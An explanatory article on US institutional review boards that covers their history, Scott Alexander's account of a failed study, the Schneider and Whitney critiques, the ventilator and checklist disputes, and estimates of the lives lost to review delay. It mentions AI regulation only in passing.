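# The case against institutional review boards: Carl Schneider, Simon Whitney and Scott Alexander, and its use in debates on AI regulation

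## What does an institutional review board do, and what happened to Scott Alexander's study?

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve a study on human subjects before it begins and can demand changes or stop it. In the United States, universities and hospitals run many of these boards, and companies run others for a fee. The boards date from the 1960s and 1970s, when the public learned that some American doctors had mistreated patients in research. Hardly anyone objects to a committee checking a trial of a new heart drug, but people disagree about how far the boards' power should extend and what harm it does. Some critics argue that review delays research so much that it causes more deaths than it prevents, and other writers have since applied that argument to proposals for regulating artificial intelligence.

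### What a board reviews, and why researchers must ask

IRBs apply the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on human-subject research. It requires a board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The other members are usually the institution's own doctors, researchers and administrators. The board checks whether the researchers have kept risks as low as the study allows, whether the likely benefits and knowledge justify the remaining risks, and whether subjects are chosen fairly. It also checks privacy protections and informed consent, which is a subject's agreement to take part after learning what the study involves and its risks.

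Federal money is one reason a study goes to a board. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2011) explained that federally funded investigators must usually obtain and document consent, and that a board reviews their work unless the regulations exempt it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for trials of the drugs and devices it regulates, whoever pays for them. Its *Protection of Human Subjects and Institutional Review Boards* (2022) proposed bringing those rules closer to the Common Rule. Medical journals generally ask authors to state that an ethics committee approved the work, and an employer may require review of all research by its staff, funded or not.

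Each institution that does non-exempt research with HHS money signs a written assurance with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the small federal office that supervises IRBs. OHRP says the assurance commits the institution's officials, boards and investigators to the regulations. OHRP can enforce it by suspending an institution's research, as its predecessor did to Duke University Medical Center and several others in the late 1990s. According to a summary of the current rules by Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, the assurance now covers only research that the federal government conducts or supports. For other research outside the FDA's remit, the strictness of review depends largely on the institution's own policy rather than on the law.

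An investigator usually begins with a training course in research ethics, then files an application with the protocol (the detailed plan of the study) and the consent form. The board's staff sort applications by risk. Some low-risk studies are called "exempt", which is a misleading word. *Revised Common Rule to Bring Welcome Changes to Exempt Status Research Categories*, a notice from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, warns researchers there that an exempt study still gets some oversight from the board. One experienced member can approve other studies of minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than in daily life or a routine examination, by "expedited" review, but only the full board can reject a study. All other studies wait for a full meeting, which many universities hold once a month.

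The board often responds first with a letter asking for changes. After approval, the investigator needs new permission to change the study, except to remove an immediate danger to subjects. The board reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, and auditors from the institution or the government may inspect the records. A board that rejects a study must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond, but no official of the institution can overrule the rejection.

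### From the cancer-cell injections to the Common Rule

In 1963 Chester Southam, a New York cancer researcher, injected live cancer cells into 22 patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn without telling them what the injections contained. At the Willowbrook State School on Staten Island, researchers were giving hepatitis to children with intellectual disabilities to study the disease. The Southam affair alarmed James Shannon, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's medical research. In 1966 he required investigators seeking NIH funding to have their research reviewed by a committee at their own institution.

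Congress made that condition law after a larger scandal. In 1972 the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had been following about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, since 1932, and had withheld treatment even after penicillin became standard. The National Research Act of 1974 required institutions seeking federal health research grants to have review boards, and it set up a commission to work out the ethical principles behind them. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 named three: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice in deciding who bears the burdens of research. According to HHS, 14 other federal departments and agencies adopted the department's regulations in 1991, which is why they are called the Common Rule.

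The government revised the rule in 2017, partly in response to complaints about paperwork. HHS's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) lists reducing "burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators" among its aims. Most of the revision took effect in January 2019, after postponements. It widened the exemptions for low-risk work. Teachers College, Columbia University's school of education, gives its staff examples of newly exempt experiments, such as solving puzzles amid noise or playing an economic game, but tells them they may not declare their own work exempt in at least one category. The revision also required consent forms to open with the key information and most federally funded multi-site studies to use a single board. Molly Klote, a former director of OHRP, told the trade newsletter RRC (2025) that nobody had collected data on whether those last two changes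 help.

### The system in 2026

The Trump administration is loosening the rules while the office that enforces them shrinks. HHS dismissed Klote in July 2025, after six months in the post. That same year it dissolved the committee that, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen, had advised OHRP since 2003. The site Puresource News, in an unsigned rewrite of a June 2026 news report, says the office has ten staff left, less than half the number it had in February 2025. When the office opened in 2000, advisers had recommended at least 42.

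A recent case suggests how much ten people can do. In 2021 OHRP learned of a suicide in a trial at the New York State Psychiatric Institute. It found failures in how the institute's board reviewed research and halted all HHS-funded clinical research there. Lisa Buchanan, who then ran OHRP's compliance division, said in a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society that the investigation took 60 to 70 per cent of the division's time. OHRP lifted the ban in October 2024. According to Puresource News, the site visit due within a year has not happened.

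OHRP's *April/May Newsletter* (2026) announced a shorter assurance form. The Transmitter's *NIH scraps policy that classified basic research in people as clinical trials* reports that NIH has dropped a policy that held basic research on people to the reporting requirements for clinical trials. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* describes a possible bigger change, a revision of the Common Rule that would exempt more low-risk research and make trivial changes to a protocol easier to handle. The revision would also redefine "undue influence" (improper pressure on a subject that falls short of a threat). Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, sees this as an attack on protections for vulnerable people. HHS had not published a draft when she wrote in September, so there was no text against which to check her fear or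 the department's promise to uphold protections.

### "My IRB Nightmare"

Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist and blogger. *My IRB Nightmare*, a 2017 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes his attempt to run a small study as a resident (a doctor in training) at a community hospital. Colleagues there were diagnosing inpatients as bipolar based on a short questionnaire, although according to the research behind it, it was only a screening test. Alexander proposed to give the questionnaire to new patients, have a senior psychiatrist he calls Dr. W interview and diagnose the same patients, and see how often the results agreed. The team admitted about twenty patients a week, so if half took part, the study would have roughly a hundred cases after three months.

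Alexander began in September 2014. He first had to take a course on research ethics, which he remembers as several hours of video about Nazi experiments, and find a senior doctor willing to act as principal investigator. He then had to fill in a 22-page application form, which the research office told him was the short version. Its questions included whether he would remove organs from participants and what he would do if one of them died.

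In October the board objected to Alexander's consent form. It wanted the study's title in large letters, but the title contained the words "bipolar disorder", which would tell patients what the questions were meant to detect. It wanted a paragraph on risks, but Alexander could think of almost none, and he expected a warning to frighten patients who were already paranoid. It also wanted signatures in pen, but the hospital forbade psychiatric patients to have pens, in case they stabbed themselves, and refused to make an exception. Dr. W eventually found a provision allowing a simpler consent form for very safe studies, and the board gave preliminary permission.

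Alexander had expected ten cases in the first week of data collection but got three. After three months he had about 25. He was due to move to another clinic, so he recruited a junior colleague to continue the study. The board took two and a half months to approve her, which left her two weeks before she moved on too. In July 2015 the board ruled that the investigators needed another consent form before they could look at the patients' diagnoses, which the investigators had written in the charts themselves. Alexander then spent a year working in another town. When he returned, he found 40 usable cases, and after three more months the total was about 70.

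In November 2016 the hospital's parent organisation decided to audit every study there. The auditor found 27 infractions, told Alexander and Dr. W that this was a fairly good result, and asked them to correct each one with the board's approval. One infraction was that the protocol said questioning would stop if a patient became violent but did not define "violent". Another was that patients had still been signing in pencil. The two men gave up and shredded the data.

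Alexander wrote most of this from memory and for comic effect. He admits that he barely remembers the dispute of July 2015, and he is joking when he has board members keep bringing up Hitler. His account of the audit is more reliable, because he had the report in front of him and quotes from it. Even in his account, the board was not the only reason the study failed. Many patients were too ill or too hostile to take part, and for a year he and Dr. W each assumed that the other was looking after the study.

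Federal law did not require everything the board demanded. In *Highlights From The Comments On My IRB Nightmare*, Alexander's follow-up post, a former university grants administrator thought his troubles came largely from his own institution. Another reader, who had done similar work with children, thought that half an hour with an IRB officer would have cleared up a good deal. Alexander admitted to some "unfair snark" and said he had not meant to condemn all boards because of one bad experience. He kept to the narrower complaint that review has spread to studies that could hardly hurt anyone, which neither reader's comment rebuts. His colleagues could use the questionnaire every day to decide who was bipolar without a committee's approval, but he needed permission to study whether it worked.

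Alexander also argued that paperwork favours large institutions over individuals, because a drug company can hire clerks to fill in the forms and a lone psychiatrist with a pet theory cannot. As a result, he argued, research tilts towards the questions that big organisations want answered. Comments he collected in 2023 on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, give this some support. One correspondent said that a friend in a large gene-therapy enterprise thought IRBs "aren't really a problem at all". But large institutions do not always get faster approval. A clinical researcher reported in the same comments that the in-house boards of big academic centres take at least twice as long as the commercial boards that smaller sites hire. A biotech entrepreneur quoted in the Slate Star Codex follow-up had waited five months for approval at the University of California, Berkeley, and five days when his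 start-up paid an outside board. Researchers like Alexander, with no budget and no choice of board, seem to be the worst placed.

In the same 2023 collection, a medical researcher who comments as "spandrel" describes almost the opposite experience to Alexander's. Spandrel works at several leading institutions and submits a project to a review board about once a month. No board had ever refused one of these studies or required more than trivial changes. For projects as small as Alexander's questionnaire, spandrel's team starts by asking the board to waive consent, arguing that there is no risk, and the board has always agreed. Spandrel suggests that this may be because the team thinks about consent from the start, or because institutions with a lot of research income have reason to run efficient boards. Neither Alexander's account nor spandrel's comes from a representative sample, and the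 two are compatible if boards vary as much as the grants administrator believed, with "almost zero uniformity" from one institution to the next.

The general case against the boards rests on two books. Carl Schneider, a professor of law and of internal medicine at the University of Michigan, wrote *The Censor's Hand* (2015). Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer who taught at Baylor College of Medicine, wrote *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023).

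## What do Schneider, Whitney and Alexander say is wrong with review boards?

Schneider wants to abolish review boards because he thinks their design was wrong from the start. Whitney wants to repair them, since he thinks they worked tolerably well until the late 1990s, when federal officials frightened universities into handing them over to compliance staff. Alexander reviewed Whitney's book on Astral Codex Ten in 2023 and agreed with most of it, but he suspected that the problem extended well beyond research. If he is right, the arrangement Whitney wants to restore would soon deteriorate again.

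### Schneider's case for abolition

Schneider mainly objects to what he calls event licensing, the requirement that researchers get permission in advance for every study. He thinks most research is too safe to justify it. In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, he compared researchers with doctors, whose misjudgments injure far more people than research does, and with journalists, who invade privacy in ways that researchers would find unethical. Neither doctors nor journalists ask a board to approve each treatment or question. The law punishes them afterwards if they do wrong, and Schneider would treat researchers the same way.

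The comparison with doctors has a weakness. A doctor who tries an unproved treatment is supposed to choose whatever seems best for the patient, whereas a researcher also wants data and may assign treatments at random to get it.

Schneider also argues that board members cannot be expert in every field they judge, and that they have more reason to refuse a study than to approve it. They risk blame if an approved study goes wrong, but refusing one risks only annoying a researcher who will need their approval again. He cites reports that dealing with boards can take up 15 per cent of a multi-site study's budget. Boards also contradict each other. Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards*, a hostile review of Schneider's book, repeats his example of a vitamin A study in which one board thought it too dangerous to give the supplement and another thought it too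 dangerous to withhold it.

One of Schneider's complaints is that boards have only vague principles to apply. He describes the Belmont Report as "more invoked than read and more read than analyzed". He goes too far in saying that boards need not explain their decisions, since they must give written reasons when they reject a study. But the researcher has nobody to appeal to, and other boards never see the reasons.

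Schneider says there is no good evidence that boards protect anyone. In comments that Alexander collected on Astral Codex Ten, Whitney similarly called the subject "a largely data-free zone". He knew of no board that tries to count the abusive proposals it turns down, which makes it hard to show whether boards prevent harm. A clinical researcher in the same comments described a liver study in which one hospital's strict board took six months longer than most to approve the work. The doctor in charge there then left patients' liver tests unread for months, including one critical result. When the hospital reported this, the board only acknowledged receipt.

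Schneider's title refers to censorship because boards can decide which questions researchers ask and how they report the answers. In his view, a researcher who wants to interview another adult needs an official's permission to talk. George Annas, a professor of health law at Boston University, agrees in *Research Censorship on Campus* (2015) that boards should leave surveys and interviews of adults alone. He bases this on academic freedom rather than constitutional law. He finds it hard to see a board as a government regulator when its members are appointed by the university and answer only to it. If boards have turned into compliance offices, he blames the universities' approach to managing risk.

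The Pacific Standard reviewer denies that board review is censorship and offers little argument. But the reviewer found that Schneider supports the charge with a quotation from a court case about Jehovah's Witnesses preaching door to door, and that he credits another quotation to the wrong scholar.

Without boards, something else would have to protect subjects. In *The Misregulation of Research?*, a review in the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report, Resnik (2015) says Schneider relies on professional self-regulation and lawsuits for damages. Schneider expects reforms to be short-lived. A reviewer in Pacific Standard replies that damages come too late, citing Dan Markingson, a psychotic young man who killed himself in 2004 after researchers pressed him into a drug trial although he could not consent. The reviewer concludes that research needs better boards, but the case could also support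 Schneider's argument, because a board had reviewed the trial.

Lawsuits are also useless for small wrongs. Researchers often pay people to fill in surveys through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and can refuse to pay by rejecting the work. Each rejection costs the worker only cents, but Amazon advises researchers to hire people with an acceptance rate of about 98 per cent, so a batch of unfair rejections can take away someone's livelihood. Two former workers told Astral Codex Ten that Amazon does not mediate and that writing to the researcher's IRB was often their only recourse. One of them said that threatening to write was often enough. That worker, who had no other income at the time, remembered researchers rejecting work en masse because they no longer wanted the data.

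Schneider and Annas would exempt these surveys from review. But the workers went to the boards after the researchers had cheated them, so their experience is a reason to have somewhere to complain, but does little to support event licensing.

### Consent forms that nobody reads

Schneider and Whitney agree that long consent forms protect institutions without informing patients. Whitney's best evidence is a 1969 experiment in which Lynn Epstein and Louis Lasagna gave people one of three consent forms for a hypothetical procedure, then tested their understanding. Those who read the short form, which listed only the major risks, scored twice as high as those who read a longer one. They were also better at noticing when their own medical history, such as an allergy, made the procedure dangerous. Alexander first reported this result backwards and later corrected it. This is one old experiment,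 and nobody in it faced a real decision. Still, its longest form was shorter than those in many real trials.

Asking for consent can also distort who takes part. *The Python's Embrace* (Whitney, 2012) describes SUPPORT, a trial of ways to help very premature babies breathe. Eighteen boards insisted on consent, although hospitals used the same treatments every day without asking for specific consent. Meeting this requirement cost $200,000. Recruitment took 48 months, and Whitney estimated that it could have taken 18 if most eligible babies had joined. The mothers who enrolled their babies were more likely to be white, insured and educated than those who did not, so the results applied less well to the families whose babies were most at risk.

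OHRP later declared every consent form in the trial defective. An admiring City Journal review of Whitney's book treats that as harassment. But the trial found that more babies survived on the higher of two oxygen levels, and parents might reasonably have wanted to know beforehand that the oxygen level could affect their baby's survival.

Annas disagrees with Schneider about informed consent, which Annas considers central to all medicine. But he would still limit consent forms to one page or replace them with a video recording of the conversation.

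### Whitney and the crackdown of the late 1990s

Whitney served on Stanford's board for two years and believed he was doing good work. In 1999 he moved to Baylor, where he heard scientists complain that boards invented hazards and demanded consent procedures apparently designed to ward off lawsuits. He came to see the system as "an ignoble defense of the powerful", but he does not blame the boards' members.

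On his account, the boards of 1974 to 1998 consisted mostly of eminent doctors who could be annoying but knew the field. Then members of Congress pressed Gary Ellis, who headed the federal office that preceded OHRP, to be stricter. Ellis suspended research or imposed lesser penalties at a dozen or so leading institutions, often for minor violations. Duke was penalised for failing to document that enough members had attended each board meeting. A suspended institution could not enrol patients or analyse data, and its researchers might lose months or years of work. Universities that had not been penalised hired administrators to make sure they never were. Northwestern's board office grew from two people in the late 1990s to 45 in 2007.

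A volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins died in 2001. Alexander dates the death to 1998 in his review and says the crackdown began with it, but the crackdown was already under way by 2001, so the death cannot have caused it. OHRP had also replaced Ellis's office by then. Greg Koski had been OHRP's director since 2000, according to IRB Advisor's *Shift in philosophy was outgoing director's goal* (2002), so his office, not Ellis's, suspended research at Hopkins.

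The rest of Whitney's history has independent support. Sarah Babb, a sociologist who once sat on Boston College's board, drew on interviews with more than fifty people in and around the boards for *Regulating Human Research*. She found that until the late 1990s a typical board had an unpaid professor as chair and one clerk. After the suspensions, institutions adopted the strictest reading of rules that federal officials had never fully explained, and they hired professionals to apply it. Paperwork mattered because federal auditors have no power to set ethical precedents, so they check whether a board followed its procedures and can prove it.

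But Northwestern was an extreme case. In a 2007 survey that Babb cites, more than half of the respondents had three or more full-time staff, and some had nine or more. Babb is less fond of the old boards than Whitney is. She says that they often ignored the letter of the regulations and could not keep up as research grew larger and more commercial, which helped cause the scandals. She finds that from about the mid-2000s the new professionals came under pressure to make review faster and cheaper, and reorganised their offices to do it.

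### The ventilator dispute of 2002

Whitney illustrates the harsher regime with two projects that stopped after federal officials intervened. Alexander retells both stories and gets important facts wrong.

One of them concerned acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a lung failure that then killed up to half of its victims. A ventilator that pushes in too much air can injure the lungs, and one that pushes in too little can leave the patient short of oxygen. In 1996 a group of hospitals called the ARDS Network began to compare large breaths, of 12 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight, with breaths half that size. It stopped in 1999 because 31 per cent of the patients on small breaths were dying, against about 40 per cent of the others. The network then started a second trial, which compared giving patients more or less fluid. (Alexander calls the network PETAL, which is the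 name of a later one.)

Two outside doctors complained to OHRP that the first trial had compared two extremes and given no group the middle settings that many doctors used. If the middle was safest, patients in both groups would have been worse off than patients outside the trial. The ARDS Network (2003) answered that there was no single usual practice to compare with, since 95 per cent of patients had been on settings between 6 and 14 millilitres before they joined the trial. The investigators also had early evidence that small breaths were safe, and thought it very unlikely that the middle was best. The complaint was at least a serious one, because Dawson, Zarin and colleagues (2009), in *Considering Usual Medical Care in Clinical Trial Design*, later treated the choice of a comparison group as a hard problem with no general answer.

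The fluid trial had a similar two-group design. OHRP passed its concerns about the trial to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the part of NIH that sponsored it. Crawshaw writes in *ARDSNetwork Mechanical Ventilation Trial Still Making Waves* that the institute then "voluntarily suspended" the trial. Alexander writes, incorrectly, that OHRP demanded a stop to it. Still, the suspension may not have been fully voluntary, since OHRP could suspend research at every hospital involved.

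A panel convened by NIH unanimously found the fluid trial "well designed, safe and important", according to *Lifesaving lung study questioned by Feds* (VUMC, 2002), a report from Vanderbilt, which was one of the hospitals taking part. The trial stayed closed while OHRP consulted eight experts of its own. In July 2003 OHRP (2003) wrote that almost all of them considered the risks reasonable. OHRP still required each hospital's board to examine more information and approve a better consent form before the trial restarted, although Alexander says that the investigators could restart at once.

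OHRP was partly right about the consent forms. Most did not mention that patients' chance of dying might depend on the group they were assigned to. Many described both ways of giving fluid as standard care, although according to the protocol nobody had tested these particular strategies in patients. The investigators conceded that the phrase was "suboptimal". OHRP also judged the forms too confusing for most people, yet it listed much more that they should have contained and did not explain how a hospital could make them both clearer and more complete.

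Alexander casts Jerry Menikoff as the villain, describing him as the OHRP director who refused to let the trial restart. But Menikoff did not become director until October 2008, according to HHS's *Jerry Menikoff to Head Office for Human Research Protections* (2008). Koski ran the office until November 2002, and Bernard Schwetz then became acting director, according to *News Briefs* (2003). Alexander approvingly quotes Koski's call for "a complete redesign" of the system.

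The dispute did do harm. Gordon Rubenfeld, a lung specialist in Seattle, told Crawshaw that many practitioners vaguely sensed that something was wrong with the ventilator study, so they carried on as before. Few of them knew that two panels had cleared it. The halt also delayed the fluid trial, but Alexander's claim that this caused thousands of deaths looks doubtful. *Comparison of two fluid-management strategies in acute lung injury* (2006) reported no significant difference in deaths between patients given more fluid and those given less, though those given less came off the ventilator sooner.

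### The checklist dispute of 2007

Peter Pronovost, a critical care doctor at Johns Hopkins, had a short checklist for preventing infections from catheters, the tubes run into patients' veins. Its steps included washing hands and removing catheters that a patient no longer needs. O'Reilly (2008) reported that more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan adopted the checklist and cut their infection rate by 66 per cent. Hopkins's board had ruled the project exempt from full review.

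In Alexander's account, OHRP shuts down the checklist study over privacy after reading an admiring article about it in the New Yorker. The surgeon Atul Gawande, newly famous for his book *The Checklist Manifesto*, then takes the case to the press and politicians. OHRP gives way, and the study resumes and proves that the checklist works.

The events happened in a different order. The units collected their data between March 2004 and September 2005, and the New England Journal of Medicine published the results in December 2006. OHRP (2007) cited that publication in its first findings, issued the following July. Drew (2008) reports in *OHRP Concludes Case Regarding Johns Hopkins University Research on Hospital Infections* that a written complaint had prompted the inquiry. Gawande wrote the New Yorker article himself in December 2007, after the project had stopped. His book came out in December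 2009, nearly two years after OHRP closed the case.

OHRP objected that Hopkins had used an exemption meant for studies of existing records, when this project changed how hospitals treated patients and collected new data on the results. The objection was not about privacy. OHRP (2007) acknowledged in November that Hopkins had told Pronovost to suspend the project until a board approved it. O'Reilly described the same event as a federal order to stop collecting data. Either way, it mainly affected data collection, in hospitals that already had the checklist.

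OHRP closed the case in February 2008, deciding that the hospitals were now using the checklist purely as treatment and so needed no approval. It added that such a study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent, though seven months earlier it had faulted Hopkins for not getting consent from the patients and staff. Even without Alexander's embellishments, the case is a good example of what he and Whitney complain about, because any hospital could use the checklist without permission, but hospitals that also measured whether it worked were breaking federal rules.

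### How Whitney and Annas would repair the boards

In 2012 Whitney's position was close to Schneider's. He wrote that the "logical response is abolition" if the critics who saw no benefit in the boards were right. By 2023 he had settled on four reforms. Researchers could do risk-free work, such as testing urine a patient has already provided, with spoken or minimal written consent. Consent forms could leave out trivial risks and focus on helping the patient understand. Each institution would run its board with little federal interference, and a small institution could give the job to a single person, according to City Journal. Finally, researchers could appeal to a dean or chancellor.

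Babb's work raises a difficulty for the proposal to leave institutions alone, which might make boards less fearful but would not make the rules clearer. American boards became defensive partly because thousands of them had to work out separately what officials in a tiny federal office wanted. In Britain and France, she notes, the government coordinates the committees and issues detailed standards. Institutions need fewer compliance staff in countries where agencies give clearer instructions, because they have less to guess at.

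Annas would therefore strengthen OHRP by making it an independent agency. It would act as a national board for the most dangerous or unusual research, including emergency research and risky studies on children. It would also hear appeals from local boards and publish its opinions so that boards could follow precedents. Members of the public would hold a majority on local boards, and the meetings would be open.

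His plan for appeals looks better than Whitney's. Alexander doubts that a dean would ever overrule a board, because the dean would take the blame if anything then went wrong. A national body would not have a university's reputation to protect, but it would need far more staff than OHRP, which had only 22 employees even when Babb visited.

### Alexander's wider explanation

Alexander likes most of Whitney's reforms but fears that they are impossible. He sees the same problem in fields that OHRP never touched, such as housing in San Francisco, where a builder may need 87 permits. He thinks this happens because people punish harm they can see and ignore benefits they miss out on. Lawyers sue a hospital that injures a patient, but not one that fails to develop a cure, so hospitals hire administrators who write rules for the worst case. When journalists and academics publicise an injury, regulators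 tighten the rules and almost never loosen them later, which creates a regulatory ratchet.

He calls this a working hypothesis, and the part about lawyers is the weakest. Babb points out that the National Research Act gives injured subjects no right to sue under it, and that lawsuits over the boards are rare. Institutions fear federal audits instead. Two readers of Astral Codex Ten described a similar build-up of rules in a technology company and in defence contracting, where managers add a step after each failure and nobody has a reason to remove one. This surprised Alexander, who had expected competition to stop companies from doing this. The readers' accounts suggest that rules can build up even when lawyers aren't the cause.

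It can also reverse, as it did when exemptions were widened in 2019. Babb writes that before then, administrators had campaigned for a more flexible reading of the old rules. Another reader described how Google tries to create the opposite pressure. A committee decides how often a service should crash, and if the service crashes less often than that, the engineers are supposed to take more risks.

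## How many lives does delay by review boards cost?

The best-known estimate of deaths from delay comes from ISIS-2, a 1980s heart attack trial that ran in 16 countries. In a 2011 article in the Journal of Internal Medicine, Whitney and Schneider used the trial to show how to calculate what they call the cost in lives, the number of people who die because ethics review delayed a study's result. They were extending an argument by Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders.

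### ISIS-2 and the formula

The trial tested aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. British doctors could obtain consent by mentioning that the patient would be taking part in research. In the United States, patients in the middle of a heart attack had to sign a 1,750-word form about the drugs' risks and benefits and the patients' rights. Britain supplied 6,000 of the 17,200 patients and the United States 400. Together, the two drugs cut deaths from heart and blood vessel disease over five weeks by 42 per cent. Collins blamed the American consent rules for delaying this result, and thought the delay had caused at least a few thousand unnecessary deaths worldwide.

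Whitney and Schneider multiply four numbers:

Cost in lives = eligible patients per month × fall in the death rate × months of delay × rise in use of the treatment

American hospitals admitted 760,000 heart attack patients in 1987, not counting federal hospitals. In the mid-1990s about 31 per cent of such patients were eligible for clot-dissolving drugs, which suggests 19,633 eligible patients a month. The treatment lowered the death rate by about 5.6 percentage points. Fewer than 1 per cent of American cardiologists used these drugs for heart attacks before the trial, and 76 per cent of eligible patients received them by 1998, a rise of about 75 points. With a delay of eight months, the sum is:

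19,633 × 5.6% × 8 × 75% ≈ 6,600

Whitney and Schneider give 6,538, apparently because they used 5.55 per cent and rounded it only for print.

If a result comes out eight months late, doctors reach every stage of adopting the treatment eight months late. The extra deaths are spread over many years, but they add up to the same total as eight months without the treatment at its eventual level of use. The calculation can therefore use the 75 per cent, even though doctors took ten years to reach it.

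The eight months come from enrolment rates. The United States enrolled 12 patients a month, Britain 177 and the other countries 322, so the trial took about 33.5 months to fill. If the United States had matched Britain's rate, the trial would have filled eight months sooner. Collins assumed a delay of only six months, which gives about 4,900 deaths. But the United States had more than four times Britain's population. At Britain's rate per head, it would have enrolled 748 patients a month, the trial would have finished 20 months sooner, and the delay would account for about 16,300 deaths.

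The answer depends mainly on how many Americans would have joined the trial if the consent form had been shorter, which nobody knows. Whitney and Schneider admit that they cannot prove how much delay the consent rules caused. American enrolment per head was about a sixtieth of Britain's (Alexander says a hundredth), but the gap may have had other causes too, such as fewer hospitals taking part. Alexander also attributes 6,000 deaths to a six-month delay, which combines Collins's figure for the delay with a death toll close to the one for eight months.

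The 5.6 per cent is slightly too high. Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for doctors, gives the death rates as 13.2 per cent with neither drug and 8.0 per cent with both, a difference of 5.2 points. The 42 per cent is a reduction in the odds of dying (deaths divided by survivors), but Whitney and Schneider seem to have applied it to the death rate itself. Correcting this lowers their estimate to about 6,100.

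Correcting for what doctors would have done without ISIS-2 is harder. According to *Historical account of reperfusion therapy and the development of cardioprotection beyond reperfusion*, a large trial called GISSI had already produced firm evidence for streptokinase in 1986. Some American doctors would presumably have started using it anyway, so the formula overstates the effect of ISIS-2. But aspirin alone reduced deaths from 11.8 to 9.4 per cent, and many patients who cannot take clot-dissolving drugs can take aspirin. The formula omits those patients and everyone outside the United States.

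Whitney and Schneider warn against treating ISIS-2 as typical, calling it "a rare protocol that shows a dramatic reduction in mortality for a common problem". To get a yearly total, they would repeat the calculation for every trial that finished that year and reduced deaths, then add up the results. They did not attempt this, and they say a complete analysis should also count the lives that regulation saves.

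### From one trial to a yearly toll

An earlier Australian estimate is based on the overall rate of medical progress. Christie, Gabriel and Dear (2007), in *Adverse effects of a multicentre system for ethics approval*, surveyed the 15 centres in a cancer trial and found that a final reply from an ethics committee took 70 days on average. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by slightly more than 1 per cent a year, or about 360 people. If every advance arrives two months late, Australia is always missing a sixth of a year's improvement, which amounts to 60 deaths a year.

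Whitney and Schneider doubt this method. Some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with research, and some came from research in other countries, which Australian committees could not have delayed.

Alexander's estimate is far larger. He writes, with "low confidence", that between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans probably die each year because of delays from review. He bases this on the Australian figure, ISIS-2, and his belief that tens of thousands of people died because boards blocked trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with COVID-19 to test vaccines. But in a later post he says that the government blocked those trials. ISIS-2 and the pandemic were also single events, so neither gives a yearly rate.

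Applying the Australian method to the United States gives a rough check. About 620,000 Americans die of cancer each year. If research reduces those deaths by 1 per cent a year, it saves 6,200 lives, and a two-month delay would lose a sixth of them, or about 1,000. If we assume, very generously, that research also reduces deaths from every other cause by 1 per cent a year, the same delay would lose 5,000 lives, since about 3 million Americans die each year. The toll would reach 10,000 with a four-month delay, which is conceivable if a board holds up each of the three usual phases of drug testing by about 40 days. For the toll to reach 100,000, review would have to hold back all of medicine by more than three years.

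The check leaves out studies that boards block and studies that researchers never propose because they expect trouble from the boards. More lives could be lost this way than through delay, but nobody has measured how many, and Alexander attributes his figure to delay.

### What review prevents

Alexander compares his estimate with the "tiny handful" of deaths that he thinks review prevents each year. Whitney could find only five people in 25 years who had died unexpectedly because of research. But those five died while the boards were operating, so the count doesn't measure how many people would have died without review. It would be low whether boards stopped almost every dangerous study or researchers hardly ever proposed one.

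Comparing periods would be more informative. Whitney found no real evidence that such deaths were more common before the crackdown of the late 1990s. That suggests the crackdown achieved little, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of review itself, because boards had already been reviewing research for three decades by then.

Boards could help to settle this by recording the studies they refuse and the dangers they remove, but Whitney complained that they keep almost no data. He knows of no board that has let outsiders check whether its suggestions improved a study's science. Koski, who had run OHRP, said there was no direct evidence that the process prevented harm. In *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (2015), the ethicist David Hunter cites a study of committees' letters to researchers, which found that most of the harms the committees had spotted were fairly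 minor. Spotting even those was a benefit only if the committees were right about them.

Deaths are also a poor measure of some of the wrongs that led to the boards. A count of deaths would probably have missed Chester Southam's cancer-cell injections.

### Hunter's objections

Hunter thinks the number of lives lost to review is much smaller than Whitney and Schneider's method implies. He points out that the ISIS-2 delay came from getting consent. Researchers should get proper consent whether or not a regulator makes them, so he would not attribute all of that delay to regulation.

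He is right that the 6,538 deaths have little to do with waiting for a board's approval. But British doctors also asked their patients, so the dispute is over how much to tell them, a brief mention or 1,750 words. Hunter accepts that the American rules may have been too strict. Epstein and Lasagna's experiment suggests that longer forms can leave people less well informed, and researchers can hardly be obliged to give patients a form they understand less. But few ethicists would now accept a mention of unspecified research as consent. Regulation can therefore fairly be blamed for only part of the eight months, and ISIS-2 doesn't show how much.

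Asking for consent in an emergency can be dangerous. Three trial researchers argued in a letter to The Lancet that it is unethical to wait for a relative's written permission when a severely injured patient needs treatment at once, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Red tape for clinical trial consent can be lethal, experts say* (2011).

The formula can also estimate the deaths caused by waiting for approval alone. In New South Wales in 2012, applications spent an average of 77 days in review, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers. Hunter calculates that a delay of this length would lead to 2,087 deaths. He calls this the Australian context but still uses the number of American heart patients. The American wait may be shorter. According to *Reducing the Time for IRB Reviews* (2017), an accreditation body found that studies needing full review waited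 a median of 39 days for a decision. For a treatment as effective and as widely needed as the one in ISIS-2, a 39-day wait would lead to about 1,000 deaths.

Hunter also objects that many trials find no benefit, and delaying those causes no deaths. This is a good reason not to multiply the ISIS-2 figure by the number of trials that boards review, but it doesn't undermine Whitney and Schneider's formula, which includes only trials that reduced deaths. They may even undercount the deaths from delay, since a trial that finds no benefit can save lives if it persuades doctors to abandon a harmful treatment.

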